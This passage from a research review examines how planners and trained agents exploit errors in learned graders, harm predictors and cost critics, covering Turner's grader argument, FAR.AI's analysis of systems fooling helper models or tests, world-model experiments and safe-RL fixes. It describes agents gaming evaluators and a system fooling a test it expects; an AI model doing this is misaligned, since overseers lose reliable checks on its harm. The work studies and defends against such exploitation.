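Turner explains this with a mother whose child is misbehaving at school. She can make the child care about working hard and behaving well, or about getting a high evaluation from her.

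The child who wants a high evaluation has a model of his mother in his head. It rates each plan for hard work and good behaviour, and he follows the plan with the highest total. At first he acts just like a child who values hard work. But his mother has a crush on the gym teacher, and the model mistakenly rates plans slightly higher when they keep him near the teacher. He begins to work a little less and spend more time near the gym. As he grows more intelligent, he studies how the model arrives at its ratings and discovers that if he plans to draw certain symbols on a blackboard and tilt his head, the model rates the plan at 10 million instead of the usual 8 or 9. A child who values hard work has no reason to look for a plan like that, because it involves no hard work.

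Turner later clarified that this was not an argument against evaluating plans at all, as many readers had thought. Someone who thinks of five ways to spend the day with his brother and picks the one that sounds the most fun still wants to have fun. The argument applies only when the agent mainly or solely optimises the grader's output. It concerns how a finished agent makes decisions, so developers may still use grades as feedback in training. It also doesn't require the agent to tamper with a physical grading device, since the errors are in the evaluation itself. Turner admitted that he was still somewhat confused about the exact boundary between the two kinds of agent and relied on examples to convey it.

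A CEM planner that minimises predicted harm fits the description, because its search has no other criterion. But it can't do what the child does with the blackboard, because it has no model of how the predictor computes its scores and can find errors only by trying plans. An agent that could reason about its grader might work out where the errors are, including isolated ones that a score-guided search would miss. Experiments with ordinary planners therefore test only part of Turner's claim.

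### Objections and replies

Critics replied that a child who values hard work has errors too, because whoever instils the value may get it slightly wrong. The mother could end up with a child who values difficult challenges, signs up for harder and harder courses and gets worse and worse grades. Similarly, a developer who tries to train an AI to value diamonds might accidentally reward it for pictures of diamonds, or for any pretty, transparent stone. As the AI became more capable, it would get better at producing the wrong thing. For the developer, this is the same conflict as the one between a planner and its grader.

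Turner agrees that an agent with good values can stumble on an error. For example, a child who wants to work harder might read a popular book about the brain and ask a friend to operate on him. Turner argues that this child would drop the plan if he foresaw the result, whereas a child who wants only a high evaluation would welcome any plan that produced one. Turner also thinks that values needn't be exact. Two pupils will probably both do well at school even if one cares slightly more about grades and the other slightly more about learning. Critics doubt that this holds for a very capable agent, because its flawed values would direct a powerful search.

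The danger to a person standing next to a robot depends on how often the robot executes a plan whose harm the predictor underestimates, regardless of whether it sought out the error or stumbled on it. This bears directly on a critic's objection to a program Turner sketched for an agent that values diamonds. The program starts with an empty plan, generates five possible changes, predicts their consequences and keeps a change if it raises the estimated value. It repeats this until no change helps. The critic said this is just another search for a high score.

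Turner answered that the difference lies in how the program generates the changes. An agent with a history of making diamonds would learn to suggest better ways of making them, while an agent with a history of earning high grades would also learn to suggest ways of exploiting the grader. The two would consider different plans even if they scored plans the same way. This reply makes the dispute easier to test, because researchers can control the source of a planner's candidate plans more easily than they can establish what an agent values.

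The source of the candidates also affects how to count the search budget. Turner observes that people usually compare only two or three plans, so selection has little chance to favour errors. Critics point out that an earlier process picked those plans from a vast number, so they are not a random sample. If training has already pushed a network toward low predicted harm, most of the search happens before the network proposes its three plans.

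Another criticism is that Turner's argument works best against a simple grader that never changes. Developers can correct a predictor when a plan turns out worse than expected, and they can have it mark down plans that look suspicious whatever their predicted consequences. The predictor needn't be perfect, only robust enough that the agent can't find its remaining errors. Turner considered a grader that improves along with the agent and saw no reason to expect it to stay ahead. A further difficulty with harm is that, unless the agent can try its plans in a simulator, developers can correct the predictor only after the damage is done.

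An agent might also anticipate its grader's weaknesses and avoid them. Before choosing a plan, it could predict that searching every plan it can think of would probably return one that fools the grader, and so use a less exhaustive method. Turner regards this as an advantage of agents with values of their own. Critics answer that an agent with a grader could do the same if it treated the score as a fallible estimate of something else. If the score itself is the goal, knowing the grader's weaknesses helps the agent exploit them. Better knowledge of the predictor's weaknesses could therefore shrink the gap if the agent is trying to reduce c, or widen it if the agent is trying to reduce ĉ.

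Humans can reflect on their own judgement but still fall for scams and destructive ideologies. Turner attributes most such cases to other people who design ideas to win followers. A critic replied that many harmful ideologies come from people who were sincerely trying to answer hard questions. If the critic is right, even a limited search by a well-meaning agent can go badly wrong, and reflection offers only partial protection.

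### When a main system exploits its helper

*AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), from the AI safety research nonprofit FAR.AI, distinguishes a main system, which acts in the world, from helper models that developers use to train or check it. According to the paper, how likely the main system is to exploit a helper depends on its incentive and ability to do so.

The main system's incentive to fool the helper is strongest when training directly rewards it for a good score from the helper. The incentive is much weaker when the main system's goal depends little on the helper's output, as with a tool that only inspects a finished model. But some incentive returns if developers use the tool's results to decide whether to stop a training run or change its settings. A system that predicts it is likely to be tested, and has long-term goals of its own, may also have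 an incentive to fool the test.

The main system's ability to find the helper's errors depends on its computing power, its information about the helper, and the number of attempts it gets. It might know only roughly how the helper works, be able to query it, or have full access to its weights and code. A single check at the end of training allows no trial and error, but developers who have spent heavily on a system may respond to a failed check by adjusting the training and testing again.

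FAR.AI used these criteria to rate several ways of training and checking AI systems, which it calls subjective ratings. It rated the risk of exploitation as high for reinforcement learning against a learned reward model, where the system has a high incentive and a medium ability to exploit the reward model. It rated the risk as low to medium for imitating human demonstrations, because training rewards the system only for matching the demonstrations. It gave auditing tools the same rating, mainly because the audited system has little ability to exploit them.

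By the same criteria, a planner that searches against a harm predictor is risky. Predicted harm is part of its objective, it can query the predictor thousands of times per decision, and it may also have access to the predictor's gradients. A safety filter that checks one proposed action gives the proposing system far less opportunity to find errors. This difference shrinks if the system learns why the filter rejected an action and tries again, as the web agent of Shen and colleagues does.

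An adversary can exploit a strong system without being clever. It may be no more than stochastic gradient descent, the standard procedure for training neural networks. FAR.AI's researchers trained a program to beat KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computation used to train KataGo. It won 97% of its games against a superhuman version. Against a KataGo without special defences, an attacking program began to win decisively after as little as 0.3% of KataGo's own training time, and against a hardened version after 6%. But the researchers rewarded the program for beating KataGo, so it had the same objective as a deliberate attacker. The result is weaker evidence about planners, which can often get a good score without exploiting anything.

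FAR.AI also considers helpers that learn during use. If people notice an exploit in time, they can correct the helper, but the main system may find new exploits faster than people can respond. The essay reports that reward models for language models gave high scores to gibberish even when developers updated them during training.

### Predictions that separate the positions

If a predictor's errors are only random noise, a larger search budget should lower both the predicted and the true harm of the chosen plan, while the gap between them slowly widens. If the planner starts to behave like an attacker, predicted harm should keep falling while true harm stops falling and then rises. If safe plans score as well as misjudged ones, predicted and true harm should both level off with a small gap between them. A growing gap is therefore weak evidence for Turner's position, since random noise also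 produces one through the optimizer's curse. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to keep the predictor fixed, vary the search budget, and measure true harm as well as predicted harm.

Evaluators could run a deliberate attacker against the same predictor, with the same budget and permitted actions. If the attacker finds large gaps between predicted and actual harm and the planner doesn't, the predictor has errors that this task doesn't lead the planner to. If both find gaps of similar size, the planner is about as dangerous as an attacker, whatever its objective.

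The positions also differ on whether the search method matters. If the gap depended only on the predictor, any two methods that reached the same predicted harm on the same task would have the same gap. Turner's reply about how agents generate plans implies that the gap also depends on where the candidate plans come from. Plans drawn from a model of competent behaviour should have smaller gaps than plans shaped by the score alone. A participant in the discussion illustrated this with a language model asked to write a long essay in praise of a company. Sampling from the model would probably give a reasonable essay, whereas a search for the highest-scoring text might return the word "good" hundreds of times.

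Tian and colleagues varied the planner and the length of the search, and found that only some planners abandon successful plans as they continue to search. They studied task cost rather than harm.

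## Experiments in which longer search gives worse plans

In nearly all the experiments below, including those of Tian and colleagues, the learned model predicts distance to a goal rather than harm. They are relevant here because a simulator shows the actual outcome of every plan, including those the agent would never have carried out, so researchers can watch the gap between predicted and actual outcomes develop during a single search.

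### Success that peaks and then falls

Tian and colleagues used world models released by other teams. Each model converts a camera image into a list of numbers, called features, and predicts how the agent's actions will change them. The goal is also an image. A plan's predicted cost ĉ is the distance between the goal's features and the features predicted for the end of the plan. Its true cost c is the distance between the goal's features and those of the image the simulator produces when the plan is run.

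The clearest result comes from the model DINO-WM on a task called Wall, in which an agent has to pass through a door into another room. For each of 148 problems, the researchers ran CEM for its usual 30 rounds of 300 sequences. They executed the plan from every round, always from the same starting position, whereas an agent would normally execute only the last plan.

The plans succeeded on 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30, and 28% after 60. The predicted cost kept falling over the first 30 rounds, but the true cost began to rise after round 11. Random noise alone wouldn't produce that rise, which is a sign that the planner has started to exploit the predictor's errors, as an attacker would.

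The declines were much smaller with another model, LeWM. Success fell from 68% to 64% on Cube, where a robot arm moves a cube, and from 80% to 77% on TwoRoom, another navigation task. Each task had 200 problems, so LeWM solved about eight fewer on Cube and six fewer on TwoRoom. Yet across the three tasks, the search lowered the predicted cost by a factor of 30 to 200.

### The adversarial rate

A longer search solves some new problems but fails others that an earlier round had solved, so the overall success rate doesn't show the full loss. Tian and colleagues therefore count the problems solved by the plan from at least one round. The *adversarial rate* is the share of these that the final plan fails. On Wall, CEM solved 122 problems in at least one round, and its final plans failed 64 of them, a rate of 52%.

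They measured the rate for thirteen combinations of model, task and planner. These include a third model, JEPA-WM, and a second planner, MPPI, which averages the sampled sequences and gives more weight to those with a low predicted cost.

| World model and task | CEM | MPPI |
|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM, Wall | 52% | 68% |
| LeWM, Reacher (moving a two-part arm) | 47% | – |
| JEPA-WM, Wall | 14% | 32% |
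| LeWM, Cube | 16% | 17% |
| LeWM, PushT (pushing a T-shaped block) | 8% | – |
| LeWM, TwoRoom | 7% | 7% |
| JEPA-WM, PushT | 6% | – |
| DINO-WM, PushT | 0% | – |
| DINO-WM, PointMaze (steering a ball) | 0% | – |

Seven combinations have a rate of 14% or more, and the other six are at 8% or below. The lower rates should be treated with some caution because the measure includes losses but not gains. On Cube, the final plans failed on 25 problems that CEM had solved earlier, but the number of successes was only about eight below its peak. Some of those plans may have ended so close to the success threshold that a tiny change decided the outcome. Such tiny changes are a less likely explanation on Wall, where the number of successes fell about 25 from its peak.

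Benchmarks usually let the agent plan again after seeing where its first plan led, which hides the losses. The standard rules for Wall allow this and also stop each search after 10 rounds. Under these rules, the same model and planner solved 88% of the problems by the second plan.

### Why some planners lose almost nothing

With DINO-WM, CEM lost half of its solved problems on Wall and none on PushT or PointMaze. Agrawal and colleagues had also found almost no gap for CEM on PointMaze, but the Wall result shows that CEM doesn't resist model error on every task.

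Tian and colleagues traced the failures on Wall to a mistake in the training data, which pairs images with records of the agent's position. In the images the agent moves two units for every unit of action, but in the position records it moves only one. The model learned both, so it predicted only half the true change in position, and CEM exploited the error by choosing actions that were too large. When they trained the model further on corrected positions, the adversarial rate dropped to 5% and success rose to 82%. The same extra training on the uncorrected records barely helped. On a smaller set of 50 problems, it gave 42% success, against 84% with the corrections. More data with the same mistake would not have fixed the problem, and the model's error on held-out data looked normal.

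In *Search or Scoring?*, Jia, Liu and colleagues (2026) offer a more general explanation. A planner can fail because it never tries a good plan, or because the model gives a bad plan a better score than a good one. To tell these cases apart, they computed the predicted cost of a plan they knew would work. If it was lower than the predicted cost of every plan the planner had tried, the failure was due to the search. This was the case for 29 of 34 failures on PushT with DINO-WM, and for none of 67 on Metaworld, a set of robot-arm tasks. On Metaworld, the model typically predicted a cost of 0.58 for the working plan, whose true cost is zero, and 0.32 for the plans CEM chose.

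According to their analysis, the effect of a longer search depends on the size of the model's errors relative to the real differences between candidate plans. A longer search mostly finds better plans when the errors are relatively small, and mostly finds plans that the model overrates when they are large. A search four times as large raised the number of successes on PushT from 62 to 70 out of 96. On Metaworld, it lowered the predicted cost in 108 of 112 tasks, but successes fell from 45 to 43. With JEPA-WM, successes on Metaworld rose from 27 to 34, but this increase could be due to chance.

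To check that the task itself wasn't responsible, Jia and colleagues kept PushT and the planner fixed and stored the numbers in the model with less precision. The model's scoring was at fault in 22% of DINO-WM's failures at full precision, 80% at 6 bits per number, and 100% at 3 bits. Longer search can therefore become unsafe on the same task just because the model has got worse.

They attribute 19 of 25 failures on Wall to the search. This and the results of Tian and colleagues can both be right, despite the apparent contradiction, because CEM may replace a good plan with an overrated one while another good plan, which it never tried, has a lower predicted cost than either.

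How well the plans work also depends on the planner. *Measuring the Planner in Latent World Model Evaluation* (Yin, Xie et al., 2026) compares CEM, which executes the average of its best sequences, with a planner that executes the single best one. Both planners used the same model on 24 PushT problems and repeated each sampled action five times. CEM solved 21 problems, and its plans had a median predicted cost of 0.075 and a true cost of 0.081. The other planner solved 6, and its true cost was 0.535, four times the predicted 0.132. Over a third of its movements lay outside the range of the training data, compared with under 1% for CEM. An average of 10 or 30 sequences is less extreme than any one of them, which probably keeps CEM from exploiting some errors that the single best sequence would exploit.

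Better or longer searches can also improve plans, so these results don't mean that agents should search as little as possible. Yin and colleagues also changed how CEM samples its actions, without changing the model or the number of plans it scores, and reduced failures from 135 to 61 in 1,188 attempts. Better search could therefore have avoided at least 55% of the original failures. In *Do Latent World Models Really Select the Right Actions?*, Zhang and Li (2026) increased the search from 320 sequences per plan to 9,000. With JEPA-WM, the success rate of a single plan rose from 12.5% to 67.4% on PushT and from 27.1% to 73.6% on Wall. They compared only two budgets, so success may have peaked somewhere in between. *Latent Geometry Beyond Search* (2026) reports results for twelve budgets from 60 to 30,000 sequences. Success levelled off at 86% on a two-room task, 68% on Cube and 76% on Reacher.

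Early in a search, the candidates differ in quality, and the model ranks many of the good ones above the bad. Later, the remaining candidates all score well, and the model's errors have more influence on the ranking. Tian and colleagues measured this on Wall by executing 50 candidates from a round. In round 10, 85% of a difference in predicted cost between two candidates was real. By round 20, only 44% was. Zhang and Li found that after the full search on PointMaze, the top-ranked candidate succeeded about as often as one picked at random from the final round (75.7% and 76.9%).

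Jia and colleagues also provide evidence that the source of the candidates matters, as Turner's reply to his critics implied. On Metaworld, they replaced 100 of the 300 sequences in CEM's first round with excerpts from recorded demonstrations. The search reached the same predicted cost as before, but it solved 88 of the 112 tasks instead of 45. Starting the search near competent behaviour can therefore produce a much better plan even when the predicted cost is the same.

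### Why the failures are hard to spot

Tian and colleagues tested whether various scores could identify bad plans before the agent executes them. They used the problems that CEM had solved in some round, and checked how well each score separated the later plans that still worked from those that no longer did. The measure is the probability that a random failing plan gets a more suspicious score than a random successful one, so guessing gives 0.5.

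| Score | Wall | Cube |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted cost | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| Distance of the predicted end state from the training data | 0.47 | 0.46 |
| Best of several other novelty scores | 0.56 | 0.63 |
| Largest action in the plan | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Share of actions outside the training range | 0.63 | 0.56 |

The predicted cost can't identify the failing plans because CEM has already made it low for every plan. Novelty scores are meant to detect inputs unlike the training data, but they are applied to the predicted outcome, which the search has pushed toward the goal image. Nearly all the failing plans had a predicted end state as close to the training data as a real image would be, but the planned actions would not lead to that state.

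The actions themselves are a little more useful for identifying bad plans, which suggests clipping them to the range of the training data. On Wall, clipping lowered the adversarial rate from 52% to 37% and raised success from 39% to 52%. On TwoRoom it nearly eliminated the losses, but success still fell from 77% to 70%, presumably because some good plans need large actions. On Cube the adversarial rate stayed at 16%. Only 3% of the actions there were out of range before clipping, so most of the bad plans must combine ordinary actions in a way that the model mispredicts. *The Content-Geometry Tradeoff in World Models* (2026) reports similarly mixed results. Without action limits, CEM drove the agent out of the arena on PushT, but on Cube the limits lowered success by a few points.

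### The round-trip check

A prediction can look realistic and still not match the actions that supposedly led to it. Tian and colleagues built a test for this mismatch into the planner. Their models predict one state for every block of five actions, and the *round-trip check* works as follows:

1. The world model predicts the state at the end of each block.
2. A small network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the sum of the five actions between them.
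3. The planner compares the estimate with the sum of the actions in the plan. The squared difference, averaged over all blocks, is the mismatch r(a).
4. The planner ranks candidates by ĉ(a) + λr(a) instead of ĉ(a), where λ sets the weight of the mismatch.

The small network learns from pairs of real images in the world model's training data. It estimates only the sum of the actions because the states don't determine the individual actions. For example, an agent that moves left and then up ends in the same place as one that moves up and then left. On TwoRoom, the network accounted for 96% of the variation in the sums, while a network trained to recover single actions did no better than guessing their average.

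Suppose a plan that works has a predicted cost of 0.3 and a mismatch of 0.1, and an overrated plan has a predicted cost of 0.1 and a mismatch of 0.5. CEM alone picks the overrated plan. With λ = 1, the totals are 0.4 and 0.6, so it picks the plan that works. The check can help without identifying every bad plan, as long as it gives bad plans a larger mismatch than good ones, by enough to outweigh the error in their predicted costs.

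On Wall, CEM's final plans contained larger movements than their predicted states showed, so the check penalised them. This raised success after 30 rounds from 39% to 76% and cut the adversarial rate from 52% to 10%. The 76% is close to the 82% from correcting the position records, although the check used neither the corrections nor any knowledge of the mistake. Stopping early would have been less effective, since CEM alone never exceeded 56% success in any round. On Cube, the check raised success from 64% to 79%. The check added at most 3.1% to planning time.

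The check helped most where the adversarial rate was high, but it sometimes lowered success elsewhere, from 67% to 52% on PushT with JEPA-WM and from 100% to 92% on PointMaze. It also does not make unlimited search safe. When the researchers doubled the search on Wall to 60 rounds, success with the check fell from 76% to 65%. The planner was optimising the sum of two learned scores, and it may have begun to exploit errors in both.

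A more accurate world model doesn't necessarily solve the problem either. Tian and colleagues recomputed some internal statistics of the TwoRoom model, which cut its error on held-out data from 0.066 to 0.012. The adversarial rate rose from 7% to 10%. The rise is small and may be chance, but the rate didn't fall even though average error dropped more than fivefold.

### Earlier cases

Researchers had seen agents exploit learned models years earlier. In *Recurrent World Models Facilitate Policy Evolution*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained a model to imitate a scene from the video game *Doom* in which the player must dodge fireballs thrown by monsters. They then trained an agent entirely inside the imitation, rewarding it for each time step it survived. In early experiments, the agent found two tricks that don't work in the real game. In some rounds, it moved in a way that kept the monsters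 from firing at all. When a fireball did begin to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving a certain way.

The imitation's randomness was adjustable. With almost none, the agent survived an average of 2,086 steps out of a possible 2,100 in the imitation, but only 193 in the real game, fewer than the 210 of an agent that moved at random. However, the monsters in this version never fired whatever the agent did, so its high score is better evidence that the model was broken than that the agent had searched out its errors. With more randomness, the imitation became harder to exploit. At the best setting, the agent survived 918 steps in the imitation and 1,092 in the real game. This experiment is closer to predicting harm than those with goal images, because the model also had to predict whether the agent was about to die.

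Boney, Di Palo and colleagues (2019), in *Regularizing Trajectory Optimization with Denoising Autoencoders*, described planning as "an adversarial attack against the agent's own forward model". In one example, they trained a network on about 500,000 steps of a simulated chemical reactor, then used 10,000 gradient steps to plan a rapid increase in production. The objective was only to bring production, pressure and the composition of the waste stream to their target values. The plan switched the valves abruptly, the reactor did not behave as the network had predicted, and the pressure exceeded its safety limit.

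Boney and colleagues also found tasks without the effect. Planners didn't exploit the model of a cart balancing a pole, which has one control, but they did exploit the model of a running robot, which has six. Gradient descent exploited the robot model much more than CEM did. Boney and colleagues concluded that the problem mainly affects tasks with many controls. Later results show that the number of controls can't be the whole explanation, because DINO-WM's adversarial rates are 52% on Wall and 0% on PushT, and both tasks use two-dimensional actions.

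### From distance to harm

A planner that uses CEM to minimise a harm estimate would also start to favour plans whose harm the predictor underestimates, once it could no longer find plans that were actually less harmful. If a robot's world model underestimated how far an arm would move, a mistake like the one on Wall, it could predict a near miss when the arm would actually collide with something.

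An adversarial rate of 52% for goals doesn't imply a similar rate for injuries. Few of the possible plans reach a given goal, so an agent that relies on a wrong prediction will usually miss it. In many tasks, however, most plans hurt nobody, so a plan chosen because of an error may well be harmless. The pressure to exploit errors may also be weaker under a harm limit. A planner can nearly always reduce the distance to a goal image a little further, but it gains nothing by lowering a harm estimate that is already acceptable. The danger under a harm limit then depends on whether harmful plans offer more reward.

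Replanning, by contrast, makes the usual benchmark figures too reassuring about irreversible harm. The planner reached 88% despite so many bad plans because an agent that ends up on the wrong side of a wall can try again. An agent that has injured someone can't undo the injury, so how often a single plan succeeds is a better guide for this kind of harm.

Developers could apply the adversarial rate to harm by running a planner in a simulator, executing the plan from every round, and counting the problems for which an earlier plan was safe and the final one harmful. Tian and colleagues suggest that about 50 problems are enough for a first test. Simulators like those Shan and colleagues used to label dropped objects and unintended contacts could measure the true harm, at least for accidents that a simulator reproduces well.

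The round-trip check tests only whether a forecast fits the planned actions, so it would miss errors in how the forecast is judged. In *Latent World Models Should Plan with Distances Along the Latent Manifold*, You, Tao and colleagues (2026) found that LeWM's distance between features is misleading when the agent is far from its goal. On TwoRoom, success fell from 91% to 27% as they moved the goals further away. Their improved distance measure still outperformed the original when both used exact simulator results instead of the model's forecasts, so the forecasts weren't the only source of error. Similarly, a harm classifier that doesn't recognise a burn would accept an accurate forecast of one, and the check would find no mismatch. The check also has no obvious counterpart for a classifier that scores text directly, because there are no predicted states from which to recover the actions.

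## Cost critics in safe reinforcement learning

Research on safe reinforcement learning offers more direct evidence about harm, because its learned models estimate a safety cost instead of the distance to a goal. In the usual simulators, an agent incurs cost when it collides with something, enters a hazard zone or exceeds a speed limit. The search takes place during training, through updates to the policy. The cost estimates also change during this search, because the agent keeps learning from the results of its actions, whereas the world models that Tian and colleagues tested stayed fixed while the planner searched.

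### The constrained problem

The standard formal setting is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It specifies a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a reward and a cost for every step, a discount factor γ between 0 and 1, and a limit d. If c_t is the cost t steps from now, the expected total cost of taking action a in state s and following the policy afterwards is

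Q_c(s, a) = E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …].

The total reward, Q_r, has the same form. The goal is to find the policy with the highest expected Q_r among those whose expected Q_c is at most d. Because the limit applies to an average, a policy can meet it and still cause an occasional collision.

The cost critic's estimate of Q_c, written Q̂_c, corresponds to the predicted harm of a plan, and Q_c itself to the true harm. Benchmarks usually state the limit per episode, so many algorithms have to convert it to the critic's discounted scale. Li, Kooij and Spaan (2026), in *Off-Policy Safe Reinforcement Learning with Constrained Optimistic Exploration*, use the formula

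d = D(1 − γ^T) / [T(1 − γ)],

where D is the limit per episode and T the number of steps. In their navigation tasks, D = 10, T = 400 and γ = 0.975, so d is almost exactly 1. If the critic's estimate is too low by 0.2, the agent can incur about 2 extra units of cost per episode without appearing to break the limit.

The *Lagrange multiplier* is the penalty weight λ, which training raises while the estimated cost exceeds the limit and lowers otherwise.

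### One round of training

*Primal-dual* methods alternate between improving the policy and adjusting λ. In simplified form, one round of the algorithm that Wu and colleagues use has four steps:

1. The agent acts and stores each state, action, reward, cost and next state in a replay buffer, a record of past experience.
2. The algorithm draws a batch of stored steps and shifts the policy toward actions with a higher Q̂_r − λQ̂_c.
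3. For each stored step, it moves the critic's estimate toward the target c_t + γQ̂_c(s′, a′), where s′ is the next state and a′ is the action the current policy would take there.
4. It changes λ to λ + η(Q̂_c − d), using the batch average of Q̂_c and a small step size η, and sets λ to zero if the result is negative.

Suppose d = 10, λ = 1 and η = 0.05. A risky action has a reward of 20 and a true cost of 12, and a cautious action has a reward of 14 and a true cost of 5. Reward minus λ times true cost is 8 for the risky action and 9 for the cautious one, so the cautious action is better. But if the critic estimates the risky action's cost at 9, that action's score rises to 11, and step 2 moves the policy toward it.

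The same underestimate that made the dangerous action attractive also weakens the penalty in step 4. The true cost of 12 would have raised λ to 1.10, but the estimate of 9 is under the limit, so λ falls to 0.95. After 20 such rounds, λ reaches zero and the agent pursues reward alone.

An error in the cost critic can set λ wrongly even when it doesn't change how the actions are ranked. Suppose the critic underestimates the cost of every action by 3. Step 2 still ranks the actions correctly, because it depends only on the differences between them. But λ stops changing only when the average estimate equals the limit of 10, at which point the true average cost is 13. The same error in the reward critic would affect neither the ranking nor λ.

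Step 4 is less vulnerable in *on-policy* methods, which learn only from new episodes of the current policy. Li and colleagues point out that these methods can compare the limit with the costs of actual episodes. *Off-policy* methods reuse the whole replay buffer, so they need far less interaction with the environment. But much of the buffer comes from earlier policies, and their recorded costs don't measure what the current policy would incur, so these methods rely on the critic.

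### How the underestimate spreads

When λ is above zero, step 2 favours actions with a low estimated cost. The policy therefore tends to settle on actions whose estimates are too low, as a planner does when it picks the lowest of several noisy estimates. Step 3 then uses those estimates in the targets for the preceding states, and later updates carry the error back to earlier states.

A simple calculation shows how large the accumulated error can get. Let B be the critic's average underestimate, and b the additional underestimate for the action the policy prefers. The target for the preceding state is then too low by γ(B + b). The critic stops changing when B = γ(B + b), which gives

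B = γb / (1 − γ).

With γ = 0.99, an error of b = 0.01 per choice accumulates to a bias of 0.99. This assumes that b is the same in every state and never shrinks, so the real bias should usually be smaller.

If an agent keeps taking an action whose cost the critic underestimates, the replay buffer collects records of the real cost, and later updates raise the estimate. But the agent has to incur the cost first, and the policy may meanwhile move to another action whose cost the critic underestimates.

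### Measurements of the bias

Researchers measure the bias by pausing training, running the current policy for many episodes, and comparing the average cost with the critic's estimate. Wu and colleagues did this for SAC-Lag, a standard off-policy method with a Lagrange multiplier, averaging the discounted cost over 100 test episodes. On both example tasks, the critic's estimate was far below the measured average, and the policy complied poorly with the cost limit.

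*Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (Gao, Ding and colleagues, 2025) reports the same bias in two on-policy methods. Constrained policy optimisation (CPO) restricts each update to policies close to the current one and enforces the cost limit directly. PID Lagrangian adjusts λ with a more responsive rule than the one in step 4. With both methods, the critic's estimates were consistently too low during training across several environments. Each comparison used 1,000 episodes.

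Gao and colleagues attribute this bias to minimising over noisy estimates, but their derivation fits off-policy methods better. It starts from an algorithm that explicitly takes the minimum over actions, whereas the on-policy methods CPO and PID Lagrangian fit their critics to fresh episodes. The on-policy result therefore confirms that the bias is common but is weaker evidence about its cause.

The most recent measurements, by Li and colleagues, cover five simulated navigation tasks with ten training runs each. Early in training, the critics underestimated the cost, and the policies exceeded the cost limit in both training and testing. Changing how the agent explored hardly affected the results on these tasks. The researchers concluded that underestimation, not exploration, is the main bottleneck in tasks with sparse costs.

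However, they attribute the underestimation to the sparsity itself. A robot that seldom touches a hazard records a cost of zero for most steps, so the critic has few examples of where costs occur. Wu and colleagues saw something similar on one navigation task, where even a deliberately raised estimate wasn't too high at first. A critic can therefore underestimate cost in such tasks even if no policy has optimised against it. Researchers could separate the effects of sparsity and optimisation by comparing the critic's error on the actions the policy prefers with its error on other actions in the same states.

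### Raising the estimate

The repair that Wu and colleagues propose is to train several cost critics on the same data from different starting weights. There are four critics for the locomotion tasks and six for the navigation tasks. The algorithm then replaces the single estimate with

mean of the estimates + k × their standard deviation,

where k was 0.5 in all tasks but one. Suppose four critics estimate a cost of 7, 8, 10 and 11, when the true cost is 12 and the limit is 10. The mean is 9 and the standard deviation is 1.58. With k = 0.5 the result is 9.8, so λ still falls, though more slowly. With k = 2 it is 12.2, and λ rises as it should.

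They combine this with an *augmented Lagrangian*, which makes the penalty respond to a violation at once. In step 2, the algorithm replaces λ with

max(0, λ + κ(Q̂_c − d)),

where Q̂_c is now the raised estimate and κ is a constant, usually 10. If λ = 1 and the estimate is 0.2 above the limit, the effective penalty triples to 3. If the estimate is 0.2 below, the penalty drops to zero, so the policy isn't pushed further than necessary.

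The two parts are meant to work together. A steadier policy keeps visiting the same region, so the critics get more data there and their cost estimates begin to converge. This shrinks their standard deviation and with it the safety margin, so the policy can approach the true limit. But if a hazard is missing from the critics' shared buffer, the estimates may converge on a value that is far too low.

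Gao and colleagues raise the estimate only near states that have already proved dangerous. Their method, MICE, stores the unsafe states that the previous policy visited. For each new state, it finds the ten most similar states in this memory and computes the extra cost

√Σ ξ / (l² + ξ),

where l is the distance to a stored state, ξ = 0.001, and the sum covers the ten neighbours. A stored state identical to the new one contributes 1 to the sum, and one at a distance of 0.1 contributes about 0.09. The algorithm scales the result and adds it to the ordinary cost in step 3. It increases the weight of this extra cost when the critic has been too low and reduces it when the critic has been too high.

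Each method was trained for ten million steps with six random seeds, at a cost limit of 25 per episode. MICE brought the critic's bias close to zero and substantially reduced violations on four navigation tasks. On four locomotion tasks with a speed limit, it stayed within the limit throughout training. Its rewards mostly matched or exceeded those of the other methods.

They also tried a simpler repair, training two cost critics and using the higher estimate. This reduced the underestimation on two tasks but didn't remove it. They attribute the remaining underestimation to the two networks still being correlated.

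MICE depends on harm that has already happened. Its memory holds only states that incurred a cost, and its weighting uses costs recorded along the current policy's trajectories. This is acceptable in a simulator. Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data in cases like autonomous driving, where collecting unsafe examples is too expensive.

### Critics trained to be pessimistic

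Another approach trains the critic to overestimate risk. *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration* (Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) uses a critic that estimates the probability of a failure that ends the episode, such as a robot falling over or toppling a block. It adds a training term that raises the estimate for actions the current policy would choose and lowers it for actions already in the buffer. This raises the estimate mainly for actions that the policy is likely to choose but the agent has seldom tried.

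The agent also uses the critic to screen its actions. It samples up to 100 actions from the policy and executes the one with the lowest estimated risk, even if none has an acceptable estimate. This screening is a small search that favours actions whose risk the critic underestimates.

In five simulated tasks, the method reduced the rate of catastrophic failures by up to 50% compared with earlier methods. But even when Bharadhwaj and colleagues set the permitted probability of failure to zero, quite a few failures occurred, mainly because the critic was inaccurate early in training. The average failure rate fell below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes. An agent that knows nothing about its environment except whether it has failed must fail a few times before its critic has anything to learn from.

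More recent methods estimate the whole distribution of future costs instead of the average. Li and colleagues pool the predictions of five such critics and, on locomotion tasks, discard the lowest predictions before averaging. On navigation tasks, they use an upper estimate that emphasises high-cost outcomes. Their critics' bias approached zero during training, while the methods they compared against, including Wu and colleagues', became overcautious or remained unstable. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* (2026) similarly limits the average cost of the worst outcomes, because a critic that estimates average cost can miss rare, high-cost outcomes.

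### Learning from fixed data

In *offline* reinforcement learning, the agent learns from a fixed dataset without trying any actions itself. This avoids accidents during training, but if the policy shifts to an action that isn't in the data and the critic underestimates its cost, the agent can't discover the error by trying the action.

DRCORL, the method introduced in *Reward-Safety Balance in Offline Safe RL via Diffusion Regularization* (Guo, Zheng and colleagues, 2025), combines three precautions. It trains the cost critics pessimistically, adds a multiple of the standard deviation across several critics to the cost estimate, and penalises the policy for departing from the behaviour in the data. The paper compares DRCORL with other methods on four simulated robots that have to move quickly without exceeding a speed limit. Each cell below gives the reward, scaled so that 0 and 1 are the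 lowest and highest episode totals in the data, and then the cost, scaled so that 1 is the limit.

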